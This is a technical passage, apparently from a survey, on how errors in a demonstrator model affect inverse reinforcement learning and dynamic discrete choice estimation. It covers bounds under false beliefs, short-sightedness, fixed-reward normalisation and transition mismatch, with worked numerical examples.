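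Log-concavity can fail when a choice has several steps, because the value of a state depends on the best next action. Hong and colleagues give a navigation problem in which it fails, and it also fails in the following example. Suppose a walker can go straight home, for a reward of 1, or go to a square and choose between a sunny path that earns w and a shaded path that earns −w, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The square is worth 2.7 both when w = 3, because the walker will take the sunny path, and when w = −3, because the walker will take the shaded one. A Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 goes to the square 85% of the time in either case, but only 27% of the time when w = 0. The log-likelihood of going to the square is therefore lower at w = 0 than at w = 3 or w = −3, which is impossible for a concave function.

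If the learner also sees which path the walker takes, the data determine w. But the log-likelihood still curves upward at w = 0, so the theorem does not apply. Strong log-concavity is therefore sufficient for the bound but not necessary for a learner to do well.

### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to two familiar human biases. In the first corollary, the demonstrator plans with false beliefs about how the environment responds to actions, a bias that several other researchers have tried to infer from behaviour. In the second, the demonstrator is short-sighted and discounts the future more steeply than the learner assumes. In both cases, the bound on the squared error grows in proportion to the size of the bias.

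For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, we can derive bounds of this kind in two steps. Suppose no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value. Let Δ be the largest value, over all states and actions, of Σ |τ1(s′ | s, a) − τ2(s′ | s, a)|, so that a breakdown rate that is off by one percentage point has Δ = 0.02. The false belief then changes no Q-value by more than

γ R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the size of the future value that the demonstrator misjudges, and the other from repeating the misjudgement at every step. Next, if no Q-value changes by more than q, the log-probability of any action changes by at most 2βq, and so the KL divergence is at most 2βq too. Multiplying by 2/c gives

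‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ 4βγ R_max Δ / (c (1 − γ)²)

For a short-sighted demonstrator, the Q-values differ by at most R_max |γ1 − γ2| / ((1 − γ1)(1 − γ2)), and the same steps give

‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ 4β R_max |γ1 − γ2| / (c (1 − γ1)(1 − γ2))

These formulas depend only on the difference between the two sets of dynamics, so they also hold when the demonstrator knows the true dynamics and the learner is mistaken.

The constants in these bounds are large. With β = 1, R_max = 1, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.90, an error of one percentage point in a transition probability gives a bound of 72 on the squared error, and a demonstrator's discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90 gives a bound of 44. If the reward has ten parameters between −1 and 1, the squared error cannot exceed 40 anyway, so neither bound rules anything out. The bounds become informative only when the bias is much smaller, the horizon is shorter or c is larger.

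These bounds are too pessimistic when the bias is small. If no Q-value changes by more than q, the KL divergence between two Boltzmann-rational policies is also at most β²q²/2, by Hoeffding's lemma. For small biases this is far below 2βq. The squared error then shrinks with the square of the bias, so the error shrinks in proportion to the bias. In the three-state example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor shifts the inferred w by 0.011, and an error of 0.001 shifts it by 0.0011.

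### Experiments with simulated and human demonstrators

A theorem with unknown constants can't be used to predict how large the errors will be in practice, so Hong and colleagues tested their conclusions on a gridworld, where states and actions are discrete, and on Lunar Lander, a continuous control task in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. In simulation, the experimenter chooses both the true reward and the demonstrator's bias, and can vary the bias to see how far the inferred parameters move. Hong and colleagues also used data from people.

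The results agreed with the positive theorem. Better models of the demonstrator led to more accurate rewards, and small biases did not produce the catastrophic errors of the adversarial construction. These results are evidence about ordinary biases in tasks with a modest number of reward parameters. They can't contradict the impossibility theorems, which require only one bad pair of rewards, and they don't establish the value of c for other tasks.

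Other experiments show that a large error in the human model can make reward inference much worse. *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) simulated demonstrators with various kinds of irrationality in random environments and in a driving task. One learner was given the demonstrator's kind of irrationality, while the other always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed inference much more than any difference between the kinds of irrationality did. An irrational demonstrator can be perfectly informative to a learner that models the irrationality correctly.

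In one of their examples, a gridworld has one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A short-sighted demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward, so it heads there. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would take that route only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the two are comparable. But the top reward could be a hundred times larger without changing the short-sighted demonstrator's behaviour.

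Here the model is badly wrong, so the large error is unsurprising under any theory. Skalse and Abate also cite the same work for the finding that reducing the misspecification can reduce the error in the reward, which is what we would expect from Hong and colleagues' theorem.

### The dispute over the assumptions

In their sensitivity paper, Skalse and Abate make three objections to this analysis. First, it assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which they say is false in most real cases. Second, many of its results need strong log-concavity, a condition they call opaque, and they note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it typically holds. Third, it measures error by the distance between parameters, which can be small for opposite preferences and large for identical ones. They add that Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

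The first two objections are closely connected, because a strongly concave function has only one maximum. If the candidates include two rewards that differ only by potential shaping with γ1 or S'-redistribution with τ1, the log-likelihood is flat between them, so c is 0 and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues' theorem is therefore compatible with the impossibility theorems, since it applies only where the choice of parameters excludes the pairs of rewards on which those theorems depend.

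The case where c is positive but tiny matters more in practice. In the earlier example, the operator's reward is 2.4 for a fast hour, 1 for a slow hour and 0 for an hour of repair. The learner is given the reward for a slow hour and has to infer the other two. It assumes that a machine breaks 25% of the time, when the true figure is 26%. It may also observe the operator, equally often, on a second machine for which it has the exact breakdown rate. The table counts only the hours when the machines are working, and it uses the curvature of the log-likelihood near the true reward as c.

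| Machines observed | c | Bound on squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misjudged machine only | 0 | None | Could be any size |
| Also one that breaks 24% of the time | 0.000002 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Also one that breaks 10% of the time | 0.0005 | 0.034 | 0.018 |

The error in the model is the same in every row, and even its average KL divergence is the same in the last two. The squared error still varies by a factor of more than 200, and the bound tracks it well. The theorem is therefore informative about this problem, but nearly all of the information is in c. Saying that small errors in the model lead to small errors in the reward, without giving c, omits the quantity that determines how large the reward errors can be.

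Hong and colleagues set identifiability aside, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Ambiguity about the reward exists even with a perfect model of behaviour, and reducing it requires something other than a better model, such as observing the demonstrator in more environments, using fewer parameters or relying on prior knowledge. Engineers who fit only a handful of feature weights may face little ambiguity. A study of whether a more accurate psychological model would improve reward inference can sensibly hold the ambiguity fixed and vary the psychological model.

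The table shows the weakness of separating identifiability from model error. When the reward is only just identifiable, the near-ambiguity multiplies any error in the model, so the inferred reward can still be badly wrong. Restricting the reward to a few parameters helps only if they can represent the true reward. If the first step of the detour actually earns 0.2 but the learner assumes it earns 0, the learner will infer about 1.23 for the second step instead of 1, and more data will not correct this.

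The third objection, about parameter distance, is correct. Under Hong and colleagues' measure, a learner that is wrong only about the temperature parameter can have a large error even though it ranks all policies correctly. A learner that reverses a very weak preference has almost no error. But the STARC distance overstates that reversal by counting it as a complete failure. A lower limit on the strength of the demonstrator's preferences would remove most of the disagreement between the two measures, because a small change to a long vector barely changes its direction.

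In the workshop example, with machines that break 24% and 25% of the time, the learner infers a reward of 2.78 for a fast hour and −1.99 for an hour of repair. On the machine that really breaks 26% of the time, this reward makes running fast better than running slow by 0.96, compared with 0.99 under the true reward. An owner who keeps that machine would lose nothing, even though the parameters look poor. On a machine that breaks 90% of the time, the inferred reward favours running slow, while the true reward still favours running fast. Parameter distance doesn't distinguish between these two uses, although an owner would care about only one of them.

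Hong and colleagues' account is therefore better for problems with few parameters, varied observations and moderately strong preferences, while Skalse and Abate's is better for problems where the reward could be almost anything. Neither has measured c across a range of realistic tasks, which would help determine how many problems are of each kind.

### Later work on the same question

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Hong and colleagues together with Skalse and Abate as evidence that reward inference can be very brittle when the behavioural model is wrong, including in continuous control. This summarises the negative theorem fairly but omits the positive one. Instead of assuming a behavioural model, the paper proposes learning the mapping from behaviour to reward directly, using tasks where the reward is already known. A short-sighted demonstrator would then be no special problem,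 as long as the training tasks included similarly short-sighted behaviour. However, the method needs training tasks whose rewards somebody can supply with confidence.

Villin and colleagues, who study which environments a learner should observe, calculate the curvature of the log-likelihood in every direction and discard the flat ones, such as those that come from potential shaping. Otherwise, noise in the data could push the estimate along a direction that the demonstrations don't constrain. The learner then needs curvature only in the remaining directions. They also measure the result by the loss from acting on the inferred reward, which avoids the objection to parameter distance.

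An appendix to their paper covers misspecified experts. It assumes that the expert behaves, in every available environment, exactly as the learner's model predicts for some reward close to the true one. One part of the loss from using the learned reward then shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other part is proportional to the expert's own loss under the true reward, and it remains however much data there is. If the learner has misjudged only how random the expert is, this second part grows at most with the square of the relative error, so a 20% error can add as much as four times the loss of a 10% error.

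The condition resembles Skalse and Abate's general rule for tolerable errors, in which the demonstrator must act like someone with a slightly different reward. It suits an expert who has slightly misunderstood the task, but it suits one with a false belief about transitions less well, because the same nearby reward has to explain the expert's behaviour in all the environments. For example, an operator who overestimates the breakdown rate of just one machine may act as if repairs were unpleasant only on that machine.

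Inexact dynamics also cause errors when people compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that cannot see the environment's state and must estimate it with an imperfect model. With suitable regularisation, the resulting bias in the error bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the error in those estimates, so reducing the estimation error a hundredfold reduces the bias about tenfold. Taking the square root of both sides of Hong and colleagues' bound gives the same form, with KL divergence in place of the error in the estimated state.

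## Economists' models of repeated choice, where one action's reward is fixed

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Economists usually deal with this by assuming they know one action's reward in every state, then inferring the rewards of the other actions. Small errors in the dynamics then usually cause small errors in the inferred rewards, but those rewards can be trusted only if the assumed one is right.

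### Rust's bus engines

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from repeated decisions among a finite list of actions. The best-known example is John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines. In each period, a manager either keeps a bus's engine or replaces it. An old engine costs more to run. Replacing it is expensive but resets the mileage to zero.

Managers who face the same mileage do not always make the same decision. Rust attributes this to things the manager knows and the researcher does not, such as that a mechanic is free this week. The model therefore adds a random shock to each action's reward, and the manager sees the shocks before choosing. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, the choice probabilities have the same softmax form as in the maximal causal entropy model with α = σ. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline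 RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two models have the same value functions and produce the same data. They differ only in how they explain the randomness. Rust's manager always takes the best action given the shocks, while the demonstrator in the maximal causal entropy model values randomness for its own sake.

Rust showed in 1994 that behaviour alone does not determine the rewards in these models. With A actions and X states there are A × X rewards to find, but the choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so behaviour gives only (A − 1) × X independent numbers and X rewards remain free. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that once the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and present and future preferences for one reference action, only one set of rewards for the other actions fits the choice probabilities.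 The researcher has to fix the discount factor because, as in the three-state choice, behaviour alone does not reveal it.

Magnac and Thesmar treat the transition probabilities as known from the data and assume the decision maker knows them too. They prove the result for two periods. Kang gives an infinite-horizon version, which leads to an explicit formula.

### Recovering the other rewards

Let a₀ be the action with the fixed reward, and let V be the soft value function:

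V(s) = σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives one expression for the soft Q-value, and the Bellman equation gives another:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + σ log π(a | s)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(S′) | s, a]

Setting them equal gives the reward:

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(S′) | s, a]

Everything on the right is known except V. For the fixed action, set r(s, a₀) = 0 and write P for its transition matrix. The same equation then becomes

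V = −σ log π(a₀) + γPV

which is a linear system with one equation per state. It has only one solution. The difference D between any two solutions would satisfy D = γPD, and since P only takes averages, the largest entry of D in absolute value could be no more than γ times itself. D must therefore be zero.

The same argument rules out potential shaping. Shaping with Φ keeps the fixed action's reward at zero only if Φ = γPΦ, which holds only if Φ is zero everywhere. Since the reward here depends only on the state and action, the pairs of rewards that the two impossibility theorems rely on cannot occur.

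### A good engine and a worn one

Suppose an engine is either good or worn. A good engine that the manager keeps wears out by the next month with probability 0.2, and a worn one stays worn. Replacement always provides a good engine for the next month. The manager replaces a good engine 5% of the time and a worn one 40% of the time. Let σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and fix the reward for replacement at 0 in both states. Then

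V(good) = −log 0.05 + 0.9 × V(good), so V(good) = 29.96

V(worn) = −log 0.40 + 0.9 × V(good) = 27.88

and the two remaining rewards are

r(good, keep) = log 0.95 + 29.96 − 0.9 × (0.8 × 29.96 + 0.2 × 27.88) = 3.32

r(worn, keep) = log 0.60 + 27.88 − 0.9 × 27.88 = 2.28

Subtracting 3.32 from every reward changes no choices and makes the numbers easier to read. Running a good engine now costs 0, running a worn one costs 1.04 a month, and a replacement costs 3.32.

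This is close to what Rust did. Kang describes replacement as the action whose payoff the researcher specifies in advance, but according to *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021), Rust assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage and that an engine with zero mileage costs nothing to run. The first assumption supplies X − 1 restrictions and the second supplies the last one needed, so the data can determine the cost of a replacement.

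Suppose the learner gets the dynamics slightly wrong. If it assumes that a good engine wears out with probability 0.21, the reward for keeping a good engine rises from 3.319 to 3.337, and the reward for keeping a worn one does not change. If it instead assumes γ = 0.91, the two rewards rise by 0.004 and 0.021. V(good) rises from 29.96 to 33.29, but subtracting the discounted future value cancels nearly all of that increase. An error of one percentage point in the wear probability therefore changes one reward by about half a percent, whereas an error of the same size in the earlier workshop example's breakdown rate left room for a reward that reversed the operator's preference.

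### How the error grows with patience

The error stays small in this example partly because replacing the engine leads to the same future whatever state it was in. V(good) − V(worn) therefore depends only on the two replacement probabilities, and it equals log(0.40/0.05) = 2.08 for every γ. An error of 0.01 in the wear rate changes the inferred reward by 0.01 × γ × 2.08, which is at most 0.021.

Fixing the reward of a different action offers less protection. Suppose the manager can either run the bus or park it, which earns nothing and leaves the engine unchanged, but cannot replace a worn engine. The manager parks 5% of the time when the engine is good and 40% of the time when it is worn. Running the bus wears out a good engine with probability 0.2, as before. The gap between V(good) and V(worn) is now 2.08/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

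| γ | Inferred reward for running a good engine | Change if the assumed wear rate is 0.21 | Change if the learner assumes that 1% of parked good engines wear out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.7 | +0.19 | −0.48 |
| 0.99 | 44.1 | +2.1 | −21.5 |
| 0.999 | 418 | +20.8 | −380 |

The table holds the manager's behaviour constant. The rewards become large because a patient manager would normally avoid running an engine that nobody can replace, so one who still runs it 95% of the time must gain a lot from it. The last column is the most worrying because an error in the fixed action's own transitions affects V directly. The effect of an error in the discount factor also grows with γ. Assuming a value 0.001 too high adds 0.04 to the reward at γ = 0.9 and 4.6 at γ = 0.99.

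In general, moving a probability of δ from one next state to another changes V by at most

γδ × (max V − min V)/(1 − γ)

The spread of V can itself grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so the worst-case error grows with 1/(1 − γ)². The error is still proportional to δ when δ is small, but for a patient demonstrator this may require δ to be much less than one percentage point.

In this respect, the safest action to choose is one that ends the problem. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues, which assumes that a reader who leaves a story gets a reward of zero and never returns. V(s) is then −σ log π(leave | s), which doesn't depend on γ or any transition probability. These enter the reward formula only once, where it subtracts the discounted expected value of the next episode.

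### The price of a wrong fixed reward

The formula returns rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly for any value of the fixed reward, so a good fit is not evidence that the value is right. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that the cost of replacing an engine may include the resale value of the old one, which may depend on its mileage. Earlier work by Kalouptsidi gives some reason to take this seriously, because it used demolition prices and found that the scrap values of ships vary dramatically from state to state.

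Suppose a good engine sells for 2 more than a worn one. The true rewards for replacing a good engine and a worn one are then 2 and 0, instead of both being 0. Adding the fixed reward to the equation for V gives true rewards of 5.68 for keeping a good engine and 4.08 for keeping a worn one. The manager still replaces 5% of good engines and 40% of worn ones, so the learner infers the same rewards for keeping them as before, 3.32 and 2.28.

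Now the company moves the bus to a rough route, where every good engine the manager keeps wears out within a month. Everyone knows about the change. The table compares what the manager does with what the learner would predict. It also includes an extreme case from Rawat and Rust's survey, in which the learner sets each reward to log π(a | s).

| Reward function | Good and worn engines replaced, old route | Good and worn engines replaced, rough route |
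|---|---|---|
| True | 5%, 40% | 9.9%, 6.9% |
| Replacement fixed at 0 | 5%, 40% | 7.6%, 18.9% |
| log π | 5%, 40% | 5%, 40% |

On the rough route, a new engine is hardly worth buying, but a good one is worth selling while it still has resale value. The manager therefore replaces good engines more often than worn ones, but the learner predicts that the manager will replace worn engines more often.

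The reward log π(a|s) fits every softmax policy π, whatever the demonstrator wants. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the value V is log 1 = 0 in every state. A demonstrator with this reward therefore has no reason to consider the future and would behave the same way under any transition function.

Like any other reward that fits the behaviour, log π still ranks policies correctly as long as the dynamics stay the same. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that log π also gives the correct difference in value between any two policies under the demonstrator's own γ and transitions. On the old route, starting with a good engine, replacing engines only when they are worn has a value 1.63 higher than never replacing them. All three reward functions in the table give this difference.

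Researchers disagree about what to call the assumption. Kang calls it a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". A test in Gao (2026), *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, resolves most of the disagreement. A normalisation is harmless for a given prediction only if all the equivalent versions of the model make that prediction. By this test, fixing the replacement reward is harmless for comparing policies on the old route but harmful for predicting behaviour on the new one. If the true replacement reward is the same in both states, fixing it is harmless for both purposes, because adding the same constant to every reward never changes a choice.

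### Predictions that do not depend on the fixed reward

Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which predictions about behaviour stay the same whatever reward the researcher fixes. If only the transitions or the discount factor change, a prediction survives only if the matrix

(I − γP_a)(I − γP)⁻¹

stays the same for every action a, where P_a is the transition matrix of that action. This seldom happens. The rough route changes the matrix for keeping an engine and leaves the one for replacement alone, so it fails the test.

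Adding a known amount to the reward of any action in any state is safe. The behaviour determines the gap between the long-run value of always keeping the engine and that of always replacing it, and a known subsidy shifts this gap by an amount the researcher can calculate. Removing an action is also safe if the remaining transitions do not change. Percentage changes are generally unsafe, because the size of a 10% change depends on the unknown cost. Giving one group of people another group's costs is also generally unsafe.

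Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5, and a firm that leaves recovers a scrap value of 10. Researchers usually identify such a model by setting either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Setting the scrap value to zero gives an inferred entry cost of −0.5, so entering seems to earn money. Setting the fixed cost to zero gives an inferred entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both versions fit the firm's behaviour exactly. When demand is low, an inactive firm enters 73.0% of the time, and the table gives the predicted rate after a subsidy.

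| Version of the model | Entry cost reduced by 0.9 | Entry cost reduced by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value set to zero | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 80.3% | 99.8% |

The two subsidies are the same in the true model, where entry costs 9 and 10% of that is 0.9. But if a researcher believes that entry costs −0.5, the percentage subsidy acts as a tax of 0.05 in the researcher's model.

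Predictions about some changes in transitions are reliable if the researcher knows more about the reward. In the same example, the researcher can measure how the firm's operating profit depends on demand, and the firm cannot influence demand. All three versions then correctly predict the effect of a change in how demand fluctuates. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions about changes in volatility or long-run averages are of this kind, so they hold if the assumed form of the reward is correct. Predictions about a change in the transitions that the firm controls would still be unreliable.

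Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested the assumption of a fixed reward on data from American farmland. An earlier model by Paul Scott had set the cost of not planting crops to zero, apart from the measured returns. They used land prices as a direct measure of V, so they didn't need this assumption and could test it, and they rejected it. They estimated that taking a field out of crops cost about $2,400 per acre on average, with a confidence interval from $1,900 to $4,050. Both models predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. Their predictions differed for a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause, and in some cases went in opposite directions.

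When a prediction depends on the fixed reward, a researcher can report a range instead of a single number. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop this approach in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, because the data determine only a limited set of predictions exactly.

The researcher also assumes a distribution for the shocks. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) notes that the researcher uses this distribution twice, first to estimate the rewards and then to solve the model for the new environment. A wrong distribution can therefore distort a prediction even if the fixed reward is right.

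### When the transitions are themselves estimates

In practice the researcher estimates both the choice probabilities and the transitions from a finite sample. With 1,600 months in which the manager kept a good engine, the estimate of the engine's wear rate would typically be off by about 0.01, and the estimate of the 5% replacement rate by about half a percentage point. When replacement is the action whose reward is fixed, estimating 5.5% instead of 5% lowers the estimated reward for keeping a good engine by 0.12, roughly six times the effect of the error in the wear rate.

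In a paper first posted in December 2025, van der Laan and colleagues show how to account for errors in both the estimated policy and the estimated transitions. Flexible machine learning methods can estimate both, but their errors bias anything calculated from the estimates, such as the value of a new policy. Their estimator first does the calculation as if the estimates were exact. It then adds a correction based on how far the observed actions and next states depart from what the estimates predict, weighted by how much each departure affects the final answer. The remaining bias depends on squares and products of the estimation errors, so if each error is a tenth as large, the bias is about a hundredth as large. If the errors shrink fast enough as data accumulate, the method also gives valid confidence intervals.

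The method also works if, instead of one action's reward, we know only the average reward in each state under some reference policy. A researcher might measure this average directly in a separate study.

The correction works because the observed next states reveal how the estimated transitions are wrong. It cannot detect that the manager assumed a different wear rate when making the decisions, because the records show only what happened to the engines.

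## Error bounds for a nearly correct transition model

Fixing the reward of one action keeps the effect of an error in τ proportionate to the error, but only if the learner knows that reward. Two other results limit the harm without requiring this knowledge. One compares the rewards that fit the behaviour under the true and the estimated transition function, and the other limits how badly the learner performs. Both are compatible with the theorem that no error in τ is small enough to guarantee a useful reward, because they measure harm in absolute terms and limit the size of the rewards.

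### Rewards that fit the true model and the estimated one

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied the whole set of rewards that are compatible with a demonstrator's behaviour, instead of the output of one algorithm. Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their results for teams of agents. The demonstrator is optimal, and the reward depends only on the state and action. For a single agent, a reward is compatible with the behaviour exactly when it has the form

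R(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(S′)] − ζ(s, a)

V can be any function of the state, and it is then the value function of the demonstrator's policy. The penalty ζ is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for all others.

Only the middle term depends on the transition function. Take any reward that is compatible with the true model τ2, keep its V and ζ, and replace τ2 with the learner's estimate τ1. The result is compatible with the estimated model, and it differs from the original reward by at most

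γ Σ |V(s′)| × |τ2(s′ | s, a) − τ1(s′ | s, a)|

where the sum runs over all next states. Suppose γ = 0.9, V is never larger than 10 in absolute value, and two of the probabilities are off by 0.01. The difference is then at most 0.9 × (10 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.01) = 0.18.

If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, V cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the limit on V rises to 100 and the same two errors allow a difference of 1.98. That is nearly the whole range from −1 to 1, so the bound is almost uninformative for a very patient demonstrator. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the result to tasks with a fixed number of steps. In these tasks, V is at most the largest reward times the number of steps left, so an error in τ matters less towards the end.

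The full bound has a second term for actions that the demonstrator never takes but the learner thinks they do. Suppose the workshop operator always runs the machine fast, the rewards are still 2.4 for a fast hour, 1 for a slow hour and 0 for repair, and the true breakdown rate is 26%. If someone logs one slow hour by mistake, the learner concludes that both speeds are optimal. It must then raise the reward for a slow hour from 1 to 1.99, and this increase of 0.99 is the penalty ζ.

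Tian and colleagues use the bound to argue for exploiting symmetry. If an arena looks the same after a quarter turn or a reflection, each step a team of robots takes there is also evidence about seven equivalent steps. They prove that adding these copies to the data never increases the worst-case error. Eight times as much data would typically cut the error in an estimated probability by a factor of about 2.8, and the first term of the bound would shrink with it.

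### One nearby reward among many

The theorem guarantees that the learner could return a reward close to the true one, but not that it will. Suppose the learner in the workshop example assumes a breakdown rate of 25% instead of 26%. All the rewards below are consistent with the operator always running the machine fast.

| Reward for a fast hour, a slow hour and repair | Better speed at 25% | Better speed at 26% |
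|---|---|---|
| 2.4, 1, 0 (true) | Fast | Fast |
| 2.38, 1, 0 | Fast | Fast |
| 2.4, 1.99, 0 | Fast | Slow |
| 42.4, 1, −200 | Fast | Slow |

The second row is the nearby reward that the theorem guarantees. It is only 0.016 away from the true one, while the formula's bound is 0.14. The bound is loose here because probability errors always sum to zero, so only differences in V between states have an effect.

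An owner who adopts either of the last two rewards and plans with the correct rate will run the machine slow. Under the true reward, a working machine is then worth 5 instead of 9.9. The last row is an extreme reward of the kind that the non-robustness theorem relies on. Requiring |V| to be at most 10 would exclude it, because its V for a broken machine is about −192, but would not exclude the third row, which contains no large numbers. The third row's reward is possible because the learner can't tell from optimal behaviour how much worse the rejected action is, so it can set ζ almost to zero. An error of one percentage point in the rate is then enough to change which action is optimal.

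A Boltzmann-rational operator would reveal ζ, since the frequency of slow hours shows how much worse they are. If the learner knows the temperature parameter, the guarantee becomes much stronger. Under τ2, every reward it could return then ranks policies like the true reward with an error added to each entry, and that error is at most

γ Σ |V(s′)| × |τ2(s′ | s, a) − τ1(s′ | s, a)|

This is the same expression as before, except that V is now computed from whichever reward the learner outputs. If the learner considers only rewards with |V| up to 10, the limit of 0.18 applies to all of them. An error of at most ε in each reward lowers a planner's return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 3.6 here, while returns can range from −10 to 10.

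Without a limit on V, the same expression is consistent with the non-robustness theorem. Reversing the operator's preference takes a potential of about 149 at an error of 0.01 and about 1,500 at an error of 0.001. In both cases γ × potential × error is about 1.2, the value a fast hour must lose before running slow becomes better.

### Copying where the expert goes

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bounds the loss in performance instead of the error in the reward. Its motivating case is a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on a car with different technical characteristics. The expert acts under τ2, while the learner infers the reward, plans and is evaluated under τ1, so τ3 equals τ1 in the notation used here.

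The learner assumes the maximal causal entropy model. It sees what share of discounted time the expert spends in each state, and it looks for a reward whose policy produces the same shares in its own world. The reward depends only on the state, because an action that suits one car may not suit another. Let d be the largest value of Σ |τ1(s′ | s, a) − τ2(s′ | s, a)| over all states and actions, and let R_max be the largest true reward in absolute value. Compared with a learner whose expert demonstrated in the learner's own world, the loss in true reward is at most

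γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and d = 0.02, the loss is at most 1.8. Raising γ to 0.99 increases this bound to 198, close to the maximum possible loss of 200.

A state-only reward gives the same return to any two policies that spend the same share of time in each state. The learner matches the expert's shares, so its return in its own environment equals the expert's return in the expert's environment. Without the mismatch, the learner would have achieved the best possible return in its own environment. The loss is therefore the difference between the best returns in the two environments. A standard result bounds this difference when the rewards are the same and the transitions are close.

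This argument doesn't depend on the inferred reward, so the bound holds even if that reward is enormous or far from the true reward.

Viano and colleagues call the bound tight and support this with a three-state example. One action leads from the start to a good state that earns 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a bad state that earns −1 per step forever. In the learner's world the first action always works, but in the expert's world it leads to the bad state 5% of the time. The expert always takes the first action, so to match the expert, the learner deliberately chooses the bad state 5% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the learner loses 0.9 of a possible 9. In general the loss is γd/(1 − γ), which is proportional to d, but the bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so here it allows a loss of 9.

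A small change to the example nearly removes this gap. Let the agent start in the good state, where it can stay or leave for the bad state. Staying always works in the learner's world, but in the expert's world it fails with probability 0.001 at every step. The learner copies this by choosing to leave with probability 0.001. Its loss is then 0.178, just under the bound of 0.180. The constants are therefore right in the worst case, but only when errors are small and repeat at every step.

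In both examples, the loss comes entirely from copying the expert's bad luck as if it were a choice, not from errors in the inferred reward. In the first, the learner infers that the good state is better by 0.33 per step, when the true difference is 2. The inferred reward still ranks every policy correctly, so its STARC distance from the true reward is 0. A planner that maximised it would always choose the good state and lose nothing.

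The proof also requires that some policy in the learner's environment can match the expert exactly. Viano and colleagues describe a condition on a system of linear equations as necessary and sufficient for this, but the condition allows negative probabilities. If the good action always works for the expert but fails 10% of the time for the learner, the equations have a solution in which the learner takes the good action with "probability" 1.11 and the bad one with −0.11. No policy can match this expert, so the proof does not cover this case. If the expert follows the maximal causal entropy model instead of acting optimally, the bound gains a term that grows with √d, so it no longer shrinks in proportion to the error.

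### How much performance fell in experiments

Viano and colleagues tested the standard algorithm on four gridworlds and on an "objectworld", where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. Moves failed and sent the agent to a random square with a probability of 0, 5 or 10% for the learner and between 0 and 20% for the expert, so d reached almost 0.4.

The learner's return fell roughly linearly as the gap widened when the expert's moves were less reliable than the learner's, but performance generally stayed good when the expert's moves were more reliable. The bound doesn't predict this asymmetry, since d is the same in both directions. The three-state example suggests that it arises because the learner deliberately reproduces an unreliable expert's accidents.

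The linear decline matches the form of the bound, but the constants are far too large for the gridworlds. One gridworld had rewards as low as −100 and a discount factor of 0.99. For a gap of five percentage points, the bound allows a loss of about 99,000, although no discounted return could be below −10,000. Viano and colleagues plotted its returns on a scale from about −150 to −300. The objectworld had rewards no lower than −2 and a discount factor of 0.7, so the bound allows a loss of about 1.6 for the same gap. They plotted its returns on a scale from about −4 to −7, so the bound is at least the right order of magnitude there.

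One proposed remedy is an algorithm that trains the learner against an imaginary opponent that occasionally takes control. It performed better than the standard algorithm when the expert's environment was much noisier than the learner's, but sometimes slightly worse otherwise.

### Small losses and small stakes

Dividing any reward function by a large enough number makes it bounded. In the coin example, a player accepts or refuses a bet on a coin that the learner wrongly thinks is fair. The troublesome reward was −49 for heads and 50 for tails, and dividing it by 50 gives −0.98 and 1. The table shows what happens if someone accepts the bet for the player because it looks good assuming the coin is fair.

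| Player's reward (heads, tails) | Average on a fair coin | Average on the actual coin | Loss from accepting | Share of what is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −49, 50 | 0.5 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 100% |
| −0.98, 1 | 0.01 | −0.0098 | 0.0098 | 100% |
| 1, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.265 | None | 0% |

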